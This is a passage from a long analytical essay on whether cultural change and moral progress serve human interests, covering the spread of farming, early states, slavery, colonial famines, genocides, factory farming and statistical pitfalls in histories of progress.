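The figures are rough because they rest on only 58 to 102 dates per region. In more than half of the simulations that fitted the Danish dates, some foragers remained at the end. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues also chose regions where migrants were thought to have brought farming, and considered only outcomes in which the farmers survived. Their estimates of how many foragers joined the farmers are too uncertain to tell us much. DNA is better evidence, and it suggests that in Europe farming spread mainly because farmers outnumbered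 foragers. In Anatolia, however, local foragers became farmers themselves.

Foragers in the Iron Gates, a stretch of the Danube, had centuries to observe the farmers living beside them, but the two groups hardly mixed. Perhaps the foragers saw that farming meant more work and worse food, and sensibly refused it. If so, their choice made no difference, because farming spread through births among the farmers. But the farmers may instead have kept them off the good land. LaPolice and colleagues also point out that the model can't distinguish foragers who took up farming willingly from those who were forced to.

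The spread of farming across Europe looks much more like group selection than subjective selection. It was slow, as group selection usually is. At the usual estimate of about a kilometre a year, farming would take 3,000 years to cross 3,000 kilometres. It also spread whether or not the groups that won out lived well.

### Grain and early states

The first farmers lived before there were states, so rulers did not force them to farm. According to dates collected by Bowles and Choi, people domesticated crops about 6,000 years before the first states arose in south-west Asia, 3,900 years before in China and 6,600 years before in Mexico. But once states existed, their rulers had a strong interest in what people grew.

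The political scientist James C. Scott developed this argument in *Against the Grain* (2017). Wheat and rice ripen above the ground at a predictable time and keep well, so a tax collector can come at harvest, measure the crop and take a share. Cassava is harder to tax because a farmer can leave it in the ground and dig up a little at a time. Scott thought early states depended on grain for this reason and used force to keep people in the fields. If he is right, rulers favoured grain because it was easy to tax, whether or not it was good for the people who grew and ate it.

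The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali tested part of Scott's argument in *The Origin of the State* (2022). They found that growing cereals instead of roots and tubers led to more hierarchy. Productive land by itself did not, contrary to the usual theory that fertile land produced a surplus, which then supported rulers. This supports Scott's account of where hierarchy came from, but it doesn't show that hierarchy made people worse off. Rulers who took grain may also have protected farmers from raiders, and states probably reduced the risk of a violent death.

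Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, takes a much darker view. He argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that early states differed little from protection rackets. Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame* describes the three conditions that Kemp thinks allow a few people to dominate the rest. The few need resources that are easy to see, store and steal, such as grain, and weapons that a small group can control, such as bronze ones, which were made from scarce metals. Their subjects must also be unable to leave because deserts, mountains or walls block the way.

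Whether people could leave matters for the view that culture served people because it depended on them. Early rulers depended completely on their farmers, but farmers who could not leave had no more leverage than Russian serfs. Foragers could walk away from a bully, so they probably had more leverage than the subjects of any early king, even though no king depended on them.

If early states mostly took from their subjects, many people should have been better off when a state fell. Kemp argues that they often were, and points out that people grew taller after the fall of Rome. Historians can easily miss such gains because palaces and royal inscriptions survive while ordinary people's wooden tools rot. The end of monument-building looks like a catastrophe to archaeologists, though for farmers the main change may have been that they no longer had to pay taxes.

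Height after a collapse is hard to interpret, though, because the survivors can be taller on average without anyone having grown taller. Suppose a village has five adults who are 160 centimetres tall and five who are 170, so the average is 165. A famine kills half of them, four of the shorter adults, who were already weak from a poor childhood, and one of the taller ones. The average is now 168. The survivors also have twice as much land each, so their children may actually grow taller, just as wages rose after the Black Death, but that gain would come from the deaths and not from the end of the state.

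Supporting Kemp's claim would require cases in which a state fell, few people died and health still improved. Good candidates are places where people left a city and carried on farming. Without such cases, it is reasonable to believe that some people did better after a collapse, but not that people in general did.

### Whether later gains count in farming's favour

Farming populations grew for thousands of years, even though in many places farmers were less healthy than foragers. Whether the additional lives could make up for the worse health depends on whether one cares about total or average welfare. But the spread of a custom is poor evidence that it makes people's lives better.

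An optimist can reply that farming's later benefits made up for the harm of its early millennia. Farming fed the towns where people later invented writing, science and vaccines, and people who moved camp every few weeks could not have built sewer systems or medical schools. People today live far longer than foragers or early farmers did. Rowthorn and Seabright themselves suggest that farming may have started economic growth for the first time.

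Farming may have benefited people in the long run, but the people it harmed did not live to see the gains. If the recovery in central Europe took 6,000 years, about 240 generations passed before it was complete. A tendency this slow is no help in predicting whether the next century's changes will be good for people. Nor did the later benefits cause farming to spread, since nobody took up farming in order to bring about advances such as antibiotics. The gains were a by-product, like the fall in marsh fever when villagers drained their land to grow wheat.

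Even part of the recovery may have had little to do with people choosing better customs. Stock and colleagues found that height and weight rose in central and northern Europe at about the time when genes for digesting milk in adulthood were spreading. Keeping cows was a useful cultural change, but populations adapted to milk in a harsh way, because the genes spread through people who lacked them leaving fewer surviving descendants.

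The optimist's best option is to claim that culture tracks human interests only under certain conditions, which most early farmers lacked. People need to be able to see what is harming them, refuse it, and stop their neighbours from shifting harm onto them. This claim is easier to defend, but it means that the progress of the last two centuries is a reason to expect more only if those conditions last.

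## Atrocities and harms that grew alongside moral progress

The foragers of Europe could do little about the farmers who outnumbered them, and many people since have been just as powerless against changes that benefited others. While Europeans wrote declarations of rights and campaigned against cruelty, ships carried more captives across the Atlantic than ever before. Colonial conquest and famine followed, and in the twentieth century governments killed millions of their own subjects. Defenders of progress usually treat these events as exceptions to the trend, while their critics think the changes that improved some lives also made the atrocities possible.

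### Slavery's busiest century

Slave ships carried about 6.5 million people from Africa between 1701 and 1800, just over half of all the captives in the Atlantic slave trade. According to Boston University's *Global African Diaspora of Slave Origin* (2023), the trade peaked at about 2 million people in the last quarter of that century, when American and French revolutionaries were declaring the rights of man. Ships carried another 3.9 million after 1800, most of them after Britain and the United States had banned the trade.

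The Atlantic slave trade grew because Europeans wanted sugar. Brewminate reports that 80 per cent of the captives went to places that grew it. Macmillan's *The Atlantic Slave Trade* describes how African rulers fought more wars to obtain captives and spent much of the profit on weapons. Most Europeans never saw any of this.

In the United States, slavery expanded with few new captives from Africa. North America received less than 4 per cent of the people who survived the Atlantic crossing, according to Slate, but the census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. The cotton gin had made cotton cheap to clean, British mills bought most of the crop, and owners and traders moved about a million enslaved people to new cotton land. In Cuba, the enslaved population rose from about 44,000 in 1774 to about 436,000 in 1841, and planters had a railway to carry their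 sugar before Spain had any railway. Brazil banned the import of captives in 1831 but hardly enforced the ban until 1850, because coffee planters wanted workers. Slavery lasted until 1886 in Cuba and 1888 in Brazil.

Industry gave political weight to the towns that petitioned against slavery, but it also supplied American slaveholders with their best customers. Trade contributed much more to slavery's growth than Enlightenment ideas did. The Saharan slave trade also grew, from about 700,000 people in the eighteenth century to 1.2 million in the nineteenth, and European philosophy had little to do with it.

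Slavery's growth is easy to explain if people choose what serves them. A family in Bristol bought sugar because they liked it, while enslaved people in Jamaica suffered to produce it. Long-distance trade had separated buyers from the people their choices harmed.

### Conquest and famine under colonial rule

European governments often justified conquest as moral reform. King Leopold II of Belgium presented his rule in the Congo partly as a campaign against slave traders, and then used forced labour to collect rubber. Sullivan and Hickel cite estimates that the population there fell by 19 per cent between 1890 and 1920, and by 15 per cent across ten colonies in central and eastern Africa, a loss of about 7 million people. Nobody took a census in 1890, so these figures are rough.

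India's famines are better documented and more fiercely disputed. *Famines in Late Nineteenth-Century India* (Sourabh and Myllyntaus, 2015) counts 24 major famines between 1850 and 1899, more than in any other recorded half-century. The World Peace Foundation's *Historic Famines* estimates that the famine of 1876–78 killed 6.1 million people. Sweeney reports that the economic historian Tirthankar Roy estimated 13 to 16 million deaths from this famine and the two that followed it in the 1890s.

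Sullivan and Hickel's totals are much higher because they include every death above a "normal" rate, whatever the cause. In the 1890s about 44.6 of every 1,000 Indians died each year, compared with 37.2 in the 1880s. In a population of roughly 285 million, the extra 7.4 deaths per 1,000 add up to about 21 million over the decade. Extending the calculation over the next two decades brings the total to 50 million. If the normal rate is instead England's in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, 27.2 per 1,000, the excess for the 1890s rises to 49 million and the total for 1881 to 1920 is 165 million. They settle on around 100 million in their Al Jazeera article, *How British colonialism killed 100 million Indians in 40 years*.

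That figure is hard to defend. Nobody knows India's death rate before British rule, but Roy points out that demographers agree the population was barely growing. If Indians then had about 45 births a year per 1,000 people, they must have had nearly 45 deaths too, which is far above the English rate. The lower estimate is also a problem, because it includes the influenza epidemic of 1918, which the historian Mike Davis says killed some 20 million people in India. That is almost the entire excess for the 1910s. Davis argues that the epidemic was so deadly there because British grain requisitions had caused malnutrition, but influenza also killed millions in countries that Britain did not rule.

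A smaller death toll would not settle who was to blame for the Victorian famines. Davis, as summarised by Watts in *Black Acts*, argues that they happened because peasants lost access to natural resources they had relied on, households became poorer, and governments lost the ability to provide relief. Roy, in *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines*, blames drought. Rainfall in 1877 was 30 per cent below normal, the worst shortfall in over a century, and the drought struck the dry Deccan plateau while the population of the northern plains kept growing. He adds that these famines stopped after 1900, although British rule continued, because railways could by then bring food to hungry districts and officials had learned to plan relief and control cholera.

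In their reply, *On the mortality crises in India under British rule*, Sullivan and Hickel say that more than 1.2 million people died in northern provinces in 1877, and that Britain exported grain and collected taxes during the worst droughts. But Roy cites research showing that exports fell after bad harvests. Research described in Mongabay-India's *Most famines in south India under British rule due to minor rainfall* (2021) found that rainfall deficits of only 13 to 17 per cent set off famines in southern India, including the one in the 1870s. If that is right, the weather explains much less than Roy thinks.

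Roy's best evidence also counts partly against him. The government's first famine relief rules required very little, and it made them much more effective only after the famines of the 1890s. Some of the later success depended on new railways and medical knowledge. But the government could probably have written some of its better 1901 rules in 1877, so many of the earlier deaths were avoidable. The improvement shows that officials could learn, though only after three disasters. It also did not prevent the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. In Developing Economics' *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023), Roy accepts that wartime food procurement caused that famine, and puts much of the blame for the lack of relief on Bengal's elected politicians.

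### Genocide and state-made famine

The deadliest famine on record happened in peacetime, under a government that had promised to end hunger. In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a plan to industrialise China rapidly. World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective* describes how the plan led to starvation. Officials pushed peasants into communes, banned private cooking and moved farm workers into other work, such as making steel in backyard furnaces. Harvests fell, but local officials competed to report enormous ones because they feared punishment and wanted promotion. The state based its share on these reports, and in many villages it took all the grain. The leadership began to reverse the policy only in 1961.

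The World Peace Foundation estimates 36 million deaths, but its *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* gives about 30 million. In an earlier book, its director, Alex de Waal, wrote of more than 18 million, according to Tufts Now's *A new book by a Fletcher research professor details the history*. Such gaps are common. The foundation's *Famine dataset Methods* (2025) warns that estimates of famine deaths rest on inconsistent methods and different assumptions about how many people would have died anyway.

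Other governments starved people on purpose. The World Peace Foundation's *Who is the World's Greatest Famine Criminal?* attributes more than 5 million deaths to Stalin, mostly in the famines of the 1930s, and more than a million to the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. Hitler's "Hunger Plan" aimed to starve at least 20 million people in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. The Nazis and their collaborators also murdered about six million Jews between 1941 and 1945. The Ottoman government killed around a million Armenians in 1915 and 1916. In 1994, Rwandan soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days.

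Famine has since become much less deadly. The foundation estimates that great famines, those with over 100,000 deaths, killed about 130 million people between 1870 and 1970 but fewer than 9 million from then until 2022. But they did not become much rarer, and deaths have started to rise again, with as many in a recent five-year period as from 1990 to 2000.

### Whether modern society made them possible

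The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that the murder of Europe's Jews required the habits of a modern office and was not a return to barbarism. A large organisation divides a task into small steps, so the clerk who schedules a train never meets the passengers. It also judges staff by how well they do their own step, which makes the purpose of the whole task seem like someone else's responsibility. In a review, Kurzweil (1991) quotes Bauman's claim that the Holocaust "was generated by bureaucracy true to its form and purpose".

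Bauman saw the Holocaust as an "inherent potential" of modern institutions, as Moses puts it in *Modernity and the Holocaust*, but he did not think that modern societies were bound to commit genocide. In *Sociology after the Holocaust*, he complained that other sociologists had carried on as if the Holocaust gave them no reason to rethink their picture of modern society. Palmer and Brzeziński's *Editors' introduction* describes how he extended the argument to communist states, which shared what he saw as the modern obsession with order.

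This directly challenges Pinker, who credits strong states with making people less violent and builds on the sociologist Norbert Elias's theory that such states also taught people self-control. Larry Ray, another sociologist, finds it odd that Bauman attacks the "myth of the civilising process" without identifying Elias as his target. But Pinker's and Bauman's accounts are compatible, because a state that disarms its citizens makes them safer from one another and also less able to resist the state.

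The main objection to Bauman's argument is that bureaucracy explains how the Nazis killed so many people but not why they wanted to. Krupa (2012), in *Auschwitz i nowoczesność*, reports that the historian Yehuda Bauer and other critics stress Nazi ideology and its irrational side. Mass killing can also happen with little bureaucratic distance between killers and victims. German units and their helpers shot well over a million Jews at close range, and many killers in Rwanda used machetes on their neighbours. In China, the bureaucracy was deadly partly because it worked badly, since officials were afraid to report accurate numbers to their superiors. Bauman is probably right that modern organisation can make a crime larger, but the same kind of organisation is used to run vaccination campaigns.

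The sociologist Michael Mann connects mass killing with democracy in *The Dark Side of Democracy* (2005). Medieval kings seldom minded if their subjects spoke different languages, because none of those subjects had a claim to rule. Once the people are supposed to rule, it matters who counts as the people, and a majority may decide that a minority does not belong. Mann thinks the danger is greatest where two ethnic groups claim a state on the same land, both have a realistic chance of getting one, and the threat of war brings radicals to power. In Yugoslavia, for instance, the republics held their first multiparty elections in 1990, and war began the next year.

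But the Ottoman, Nazi and Rwandan governments that organised genocide were not democracies, and Mann accepts that stable democracies rarely murder their own citizens. Rulers also expelled whole peoples long before belief in popular rule was widespread, as when Spain's monarchs drove out the Jews in 1492. Mann's evidence therefore fits a narrower claim better, that nationalism is dangerous where political institutions are weak and people are still fighting over who belongs to the nation.

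A simpler explanation is that the capacity to do harm grew faster than restraint. If a new government is half as willing as the last one to sacrifice its subjects but can reach ten times as many, the expected harm is five times as great, even though the rulers have improved. No Chinese emperor could have closed the kitchens of several hundred million people. However, famine deaths have fallen sharply since 1970, even as governments have gained still more power. A government can use the same railway to remove grain from a region or to deliver it, so greater capacity increases the effect of its choices without determining them.

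Some thinkers blame Enlightenment values. Azure quotes the philosopher Philippe Lacoue-Labarthe, who wrote that Auschwitz revealed "the essence of the West". Pinker and others reply that the Nazis rejected the Enlightenment's central commitments, including equal rights and the worth of each individual. That is clearly true of the Nazis, but less so of colonial officials who cited free trade and civilisation, or of communists who claimed to act for all humanity. If we credit the Enlightenment with every good result and call every bad one a betrayal of it, no evidence could count against it. The claim that culture serves people is about all of culture, so its defenders have to account for Nazism whatever its origins.

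Defenders of progress also point out that the United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and that few governments now defend genocide openly. That is good evidence that the norm changed, but weaker evidence that societies correct themselves. Foreign armies stopped the Holocaust. The Chinese leadership did change its own policy, but it kept the famine so secret that villagers often thought only their own district had starved, and people could not learn from a disaster their government had hidden.

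### Farmed animals

Industrial animal farming is still growing. Using United Nations data, Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) counts 87.9 billion land animals killed for food in 2024, nearly eleven for every person. Most were chickens. The total rose by 1.85 per cent in a year, more than twice as fast as the human population. Fish farms also kill about 111 billion fish a year, according to a very uncertain estimate in Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed*. *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033* predicts that farms will kill about 230 billion more shrimps and 4 trillion more insects in 2033 than in 2023.

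Farmers can produce cheap meat by keeping fast-growing animals indoors at high density. Green Queen reports an estimate that factory farms hold about 23 billion land animals at any one time, 74 per cent of all those farmed. Our World in Data's *Every second, 10 cows, 47 pigs, and 2,400 chickens are slaughtered* describes how farmers take calves from their mothers soon after birth and commonly castrate piglets and cut off their tails without anaesthetic.

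These numbers may trouble even someone who thinks animals matter very little. If a farm animal's suffering counts for a thousandth of a person's, 23 billion suffering animals count as much as 23 million suffering people, which is not far below the number of people in forced labour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter at all can ignore this calculation, but that view is no longer common. Britain has had a law against cruelty to cattle since 1822. People's stated concern for animals grew, but the harm they paid for grew much faster. This is poor evidence for the theory that sympathy drives reform even when reform requires sacrifice.

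Animal suffering is evidence against moral progress, but it is not direct evidence against the claim that culture tracks human interests. Cheap meat and eggs have improved many people's diets, and most of those people enjoy eating them. Factory farming does harm people indirectly by polluting rivers, breeding new strains of influenza and making antibiotics less effective, but a hen's life would be just as bad for the hen without these effects. Culture could therefore serve human interests better every year while human conduct became morally worse.

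### Evan Williams on undiscovered wrongs

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that present-day Western societies are probably committing some terrible wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing, closer to death or slavery than to insult, that has millions of victims and for which many members of society share responsibility. He assumes objective moral truths exist, so a relativist can reject the argument at the start.

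His first reason is that nearly all other societies have oppressed people on grounds such as race, sex or religion, fought unnecessary wars or tortured prisoners. He suspects that many of those responsible sincerely thought they were behaving well. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to get everything right.

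One weakness of this argument is that errors can shrink. Every old map contained mistakes, so today's maps probably do too, but it doesn't follow that they leave out a continent. Williams replies that the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right, and his own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted. That is a fair reply about his generation, but it will lose force if values come to change less. History also suggests that at least some people usually recognise great wrongs at the time. Most educated Britons disapproved of slavery decades before they acted against it. If that is typical, today's catastrophe is probably something that people already criticise, such as factory farming.

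The second reason is that there are so many ways to go wrong. Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure that each of 15 practices, such as the prison system or the treatment of the world's poor, is not a catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95^15 ≈ 0.46.

So a person can be confident about every practice and still think it more likely than not that at least one is catastrophic.

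The result depends on the assumptions. If the judgements are either all right or all wrong, perhaps because they rest on one moral theory, the chance that they are all right could be as high as 95 per cent. If no two of the practices could be catastrophic at once, it falls to 25 per cent. Williams notes that some possible mistakes exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. If someone is 99 per cent sure about each practice, the figure for independent judgements rises to 86 per cent. Williams thinks his numbers are cautious, since the real list is longer and some items on it are much more doubtful. The argument gives good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't support a precise estimate.

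Even if Williams is right about an undiscovered catastrophe, moral progress may be real, because a society can end one great wrong while committing another. Such a catastrophe need not count against the claim that culture tracks human interests, because the possible victims he lists include animals as well as people such as prisoners and the very poor.

Williams wants societies to put far more effort into finding their mistakes, and to keep their laws easy to change. In 1861 Congress passed an amendment that would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, though too few states ratified it. Williams is right that such a rule would have been disastrous. But laws that are easy to change are also easy to make worse. In France, for example, some men lost the vote in 1850.

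## How the choice of measures and dates shapes stories of progress

If Williams is right that people today are probably committing some great wrong without noticing it, their values are an unreliable standard for judging the past. Historians who write about several centuries have a related problem, because they have to leave almost everything out and may be tempted to keep whatever led to the present.

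### Butterfield and Whig history

In *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931), the historian Herbert Butterfield objected to studying the past "with direct and perpetual reference to the present". He named the habit after the Whigs, a British party whose historians described English history as a long struggle for liberty that their side had won. Such histories divide people into those who helped progress and those who hindered it.

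Butterfield's main example is Martin Luther. A Whig historian traces modern religious liberty to Luther's revolt against the Pope. But Luther, like the popes, wanted a society governed by the one true religion, and Butterfield thinks he would have been horrified by the liberty that people now credit to him. Religious liberty arose largely because neither side could get rid of the other, so governments had to find a way for two churches to coexist in one country. Where Calvinists were in control, in Geneva and New England, the result was not especially liberal. In seventeenth-century England they helped the cause of liberty because they were a minority and the government opposed them.

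If this is right, religious liberty began as a by-product of a stalemate. The people who kept it may have had better reasons, since some of them had seen religious war.

Butterfield thought people could bring a belief in progress to history as long as they knew they were doing so. The mistake is to select events that fit the belief and then present the result as a lesson of history. Hegel's history of freedom is a good example. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, it has four stages and ends in Prussia, where he lived.

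Haughton (2025), in *Dispelling ‘das Herbert Butterfieldproblem’*, goes further and argues that Butterfield had his own theory of progress, in which opposing parties produce it together and neither can take the credit. This fits Butterfield's claim that the British constitution came from the constant collision of Whigs and Tories. But Butterfield also denied that historians can show which way of life is better. A historian might prove, for instance, that the Inquisition caused Spain to lose its power without proving that it made Spaniards unhappy. Butterfield's work therefore offers doubtful support to anyone who wants to use history to show that life improved.

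### True figures that mislead

Statistics can have the same fault as Whig history. Suppose twenty measures of social life each had an even chance of getting better or worse over a century. About ten would get better, and a book with a chapter on each of those ten would show improvement in every chapter. A pessimist could write an equally accurate book about the other ten.

*Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?*, a critical essay on research into that question, describes an American born in 1940 whose parents taught that morality meant going to church, staying chaste until marriage, loving one's country, working hard and avoiding drugs. By 2020 church membership had fallen from 75 to 50 per cent, and trust in government from 75 to 20. Premarital sex had risen from 20 to 75 per cent and marijuana use from 4 to 49. The share of men of prime working age outside the labour force had quadrupled.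 The country got worse by all these measures, but its treatment of black, gay and disabled Americans improved on every count. The essay suggests that wealth makes chastity and hard work less necessary and makes compassion easier. If so, the overall verdict depends on how much weight each virtue gets.

The starting year matters just as much. According to the same essay, the United States has less homicide than in 1900 and less violent crime than in 1990, but about two and a half times as much violent crime as in the 1960s. A writer could argue for either progress or decline by giving only one of these comparisons. The starting year also complicated the dispute about early poverty, because European wages fell from an unusual peak that followed the Black Death.

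An average can rise even when most people become worse off. Suppose a colony has 100 planters who earn 100 each and 900 enslaved people who live on the equivalent of 10 each. When the sugar trade booms, each planter's income rises to 300, while each enslaved person's falls to 8 because the owners spend less on food. Average income almost doubles, from 19 to about 37, but nine people in ten are worse off. The median, which is the income of the person in the middle, reflects their loss because it falls from 10 to 8.

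A table of death rates in the colonies would leave out the roughly 1.8 million captives who died on slave ships in the Atlantic trade, because it covers captives only after they landed. Missing deaths can make the present look better, but they can also hide progress. Suppose 25 of every 100 babies in a parish die in their first year, and 8 of those die before baptism, so the priest never records them. The register then shows 17 deaths among 92 babies, or 18 per cent. A century later, the true rate has fallen to 20 per cent, but a clerk now records every birth and death, so the recorded rate has risen from 18 to 20 per cent.

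### Average and total welfare

If the size of a population changed, even complete welfare figures don't settle whether life improved. Suppose a region supports 1,000 foragers, each with a welfare of 60 on some agreed scale, and later supports 3,000 farmers with a welfare of 40 each. Average welfare has fallen by a third, but total welfare has doubled, from 60,000 to 120,000.

The total also depends on where zero is, meaning the point below which a life is worse than no life. If that point is at 45, the foragers' total is 15,000 and the farmers' is −15,000. Nobody knows how to find this point for people who died 8,000 years ago.

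A plague can have the opposite effect, raising average welfare while lowering the total. If 40 of a village's 100 people die, and the survivors' welfare rises from 50 to 65 because each now has more land, the average goes up by 30 per cent while the total falls from 5,000 to 3,900. It would be perverse to call this an improvement. But judging by total welfare has its own problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would have more total welfare than ten billion people with excellent lives, and so would count as better.

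The claim that culture serves its carriers is about how well people live, not how many there are, so average welfare is more relevant than the total. However, the average has to be taken over whole lives, because an average over survivors leaves out the decades that a villager loses by dying of plague at 20.

### If values wander

None of these corrections affects the values that people use to judge the past. People learn their values from their society, so if a society's values change, its members will judge the change by the new values.

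Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, describes an extreme version of this problem. He supposes that a culture's morality consists of 26 values, such as racial equality or sexual purity, and that each lies between −1 and +1 depending on how much the culture prizes it. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these values shift by chance, so there is no moral progress. People would still believe in it, because they endorse whatever values they happen to have.

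The mathematics is simple. Let each of n values move up or down by a step of size s every generation, with equal chances. The gap between today's values and those of k generations ago is the sum of the k steps in between. Because the steps are independent, their squares add up and the other terms cancel on average. The expected squared distance from today's values is therefore

n × s² × k,

which is proportional to the time before the present. With 26 values and steps of 0.05, the typical distance is about 1.0 sixteen generations ago, 0.5 four generations ago and 0.25 one generation ago. (The formula fails once values start to reach the ends of the scale.) Someone who looks back over those sixteen generations will usually see people coming closer and closer to the right view. So would someone in 1600 or 2400, although the three of them would disagree about what the right view is.

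Growing agreement with today's morality is not by itself evidence of progress, since a random walk in values would produce it too. This doesn't show that values do wander randomly, or that nothing improved.

Schwitzgebel would tell the two apart by looking for values that cultures rarely abandon once they hold them, and for trends that run the same way in different cultures over long periods. Huemer is confident that the liberal trend "is not a random walk", and surveys support him for at least the last few decades. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) studied opinion on 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They assume that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty appeal to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity appeal mainly to conservatives.

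An invented example shows how this could change the views of a whole society. Half the population accepts gay marriage, including 500 of 1,000 liberals, and each person discusses it with one random person a year. Of the 500 liberals who oppose it, 250 meet a supporter, and a fifth of those, 50 people, change their minds. Of the 500 who accept it, 250 meet an opponent, but the opponents' arguments about purity and authority persuade only a tenth of them, 25 people. Acceptance among liberals rises to 52.5 per cent. Conservatives find both sides' arguments equally persuasive, so at first as many switch one way as the other. But as supporters become more common, conservatives hear their arguments more often and begin to shift towards acceptance too.

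The survey data fit the theory. Opinion tended to move toward the side with more arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, and the effect was stronger in societies that rely more on such arguments. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a related change in ordinary manners since the early 2000s. A pure random walk would not produce this pattern. But the surveys on moral issues began only in the 1980s, and Schwitzgebel allows that even random trends might keep their momentum for decades or centuries. The trend also need not be an improvement, because the model would work just as well if the arguments that persuade most people were bad ones.

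Hanson favors a different predictable cause, rising wealth. In *Testing Moral Progress*, a reply to Huemer, he points out that countries' values change in much the way Huemer describes as they get richer, and that the change is unusually large when wealth jumps. He adds that moral learning shouldn't produce a steady trend. A rational person who expects to think worse of slavery next year already has reason to think worse of it now, so only surprises should change her mind, and nobody can predict which way a surprise will change it.

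Hanson is right that ideal reasoners wouldn't change their views in a predictable direction, but societies learn slowly, so a steady trend is compatible with learning. Once a few doctors accepted germ theory, people could have predicted that hand-washing would keep spreading for decades. But wealth explains better than learning why these values are more common in rich countries than in poor ones, since people everywhere can hear the same arguments.

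Some evidence of progress avoids the random-walk problem. When fewer children die, life has improved by the standards of parents in 1700 as well as by those of parents now. Some parents in the past abandoned newborns they could not feed, but people also prayed over sick children and paid healers to treat them. Having enough to eat and not being beaten are also improvements by the standards of both periods. Enslaved people wanted freedom without needing modern values, so abolition was progress by their standards too.

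The spread of sexual freedom and the decline of religious authority are harder to count as progress, because many people in 1700 would have called both disasters. These changes may still be good, but their defenders have to argue for them directly, because the trend itself is not evidence that they are good.

### The illusion of moral decline

Most people judge the past too favourably, though historians of progress may have the opposite bias. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) collected 177 survey questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of these questions, a majority said that morality had declined, and people were as likely to say so in 1949 as in 2019. Results from 59 other countries were similar. People did make exceptions, and 59 per cent of Americans said, for example, that the treatment of African Americans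 had improved.

Mastroianni and Gilbert also asked 387 Americans to rate from 1 to 7 how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at various times.

| Time | Average rating |
|---|---|
| 40 years before the participant's birth | 5.05 |
| 20 years before the participant's birth | 5.14 |
| Year of the participant's birth | 5.13 |
| 20 years after the participant's birth | 4.96 |
| 2021 | 4.27 |

On average, participants thought the decline had begun around the time they were born. Handley-Miner and M. (2024), in *Are people less moral than they used to be?*, repeated the experiment with 533 people and found the same pattern.

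Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear more bad news than good about strangers, and that bad memories fade faster than good ones. Together, these effects would make the present seem worse than it is and the past seem better. This would explain why people see no decline before their own birth, and why participants in another experiment thought that the people they knew personally had improved.

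The belief that morality has declined is an illusion only if morality did not decline. To check, Mastroianni and Gilbert found 107 questions about current behaviour that pollsters had asked repeatedly between 1965 and 2020, such as whether people had recently let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variance in the answers, so they concluded that little had changed.

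That figure is much less reassuring than it sounds. According to the critical essay, the share of Americans who trust other people fell from about 45 to 30 per cent over fifty years, yet the year explained only 0.8 per cent of the variance. The essay expresses uncertainty about how both can be true, but the figures are consistent. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is the share who say yes times the share who say no, here about 0.375 × 0.625 = 0.234. A steady fall of 15 points contributes a variance of 0.15² / 12, or about 0.002, which is 0.8 per cent of the total. By the same calculation, 0.3 per cent could correspond to a change of nine points.

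Most of the questions also cover only about 2000 to 2015. Mastroianni and Gilbert cite some better evidence, a study which found that cooperation in laboratory games rose between 1956 and 2017. People probably exaggerate the decline, but the surveys can't show that there was none.

Another explanation in the essay is that each generation judges by the standards it grew up with. If values follow a random walk, someone who keeps the values of her youth will see society move away from them. But if this were the full explanation, she should also think that people were getting better until she was born. The ratings hardly change before birth, and the small rise in the table could easily be chance. Participants may have known too little about those years to have a view.

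The two biases don't cancel out. Nostalgia distorts how people see the decades they remember, so it doesn't correct a flattering history of the last five centuries.

### Judging a change by how it came about

If today's values are a suspect standard, one could judge progress by how a change happened rather than by whether its outcome looks good. In *Progress and Regression* (2025), Jaeggi argues that a society makes progress when it learns from its crises and gets better at solving its problems, and regresses when something blocks that learning. She hopes to avoid the old habit of ranking other cultures below the West, and to give societies that are proud of their progress a way to criticise themselves.

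Sauer objects that learning is neither sufficient nor necessary for progress. Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference in 1942 drew on experience to work out how to murder millions of people, which was learning but not progress. And a fall in infant mortality from 40 per cent to almost nothing is good whether or not learning caused it. He adds that Jaeggi's standard also ranks societies, since some will have learned more than others.

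Jaeggi could reply that the Nazis had blocked learning by silencing anyone who might have objected. But then she has to say whose objections a society should learn from, which is already a moral judgement. Her account works better as a guide to evidence than as a definition. A norm's spread is better evidence that it serves the people it affects when they are free to criticise it than when it spreads by conquest.

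Sauer's own test is to ask which way of life people prefer once they have tried both. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back. Napoleon's France is a counterexample, but the people there who wanted slavery back had never been slaves.

### A fairer test

A fair test of progress could start with what people complained about at the time. In 1789, for example, parishes across France drew up lists of grievances for the king, many of them about taxes and dues to landlords. A researcher could choose measures from lists like these before finding out how those measures changed, and decide in advance which years to compare and what result would count against progress. Enslaved people could seldom submit complaints, but many ran away, which shows that they objected to being enslaved. The researcher would have to report results for each group separately and include people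 who died young.

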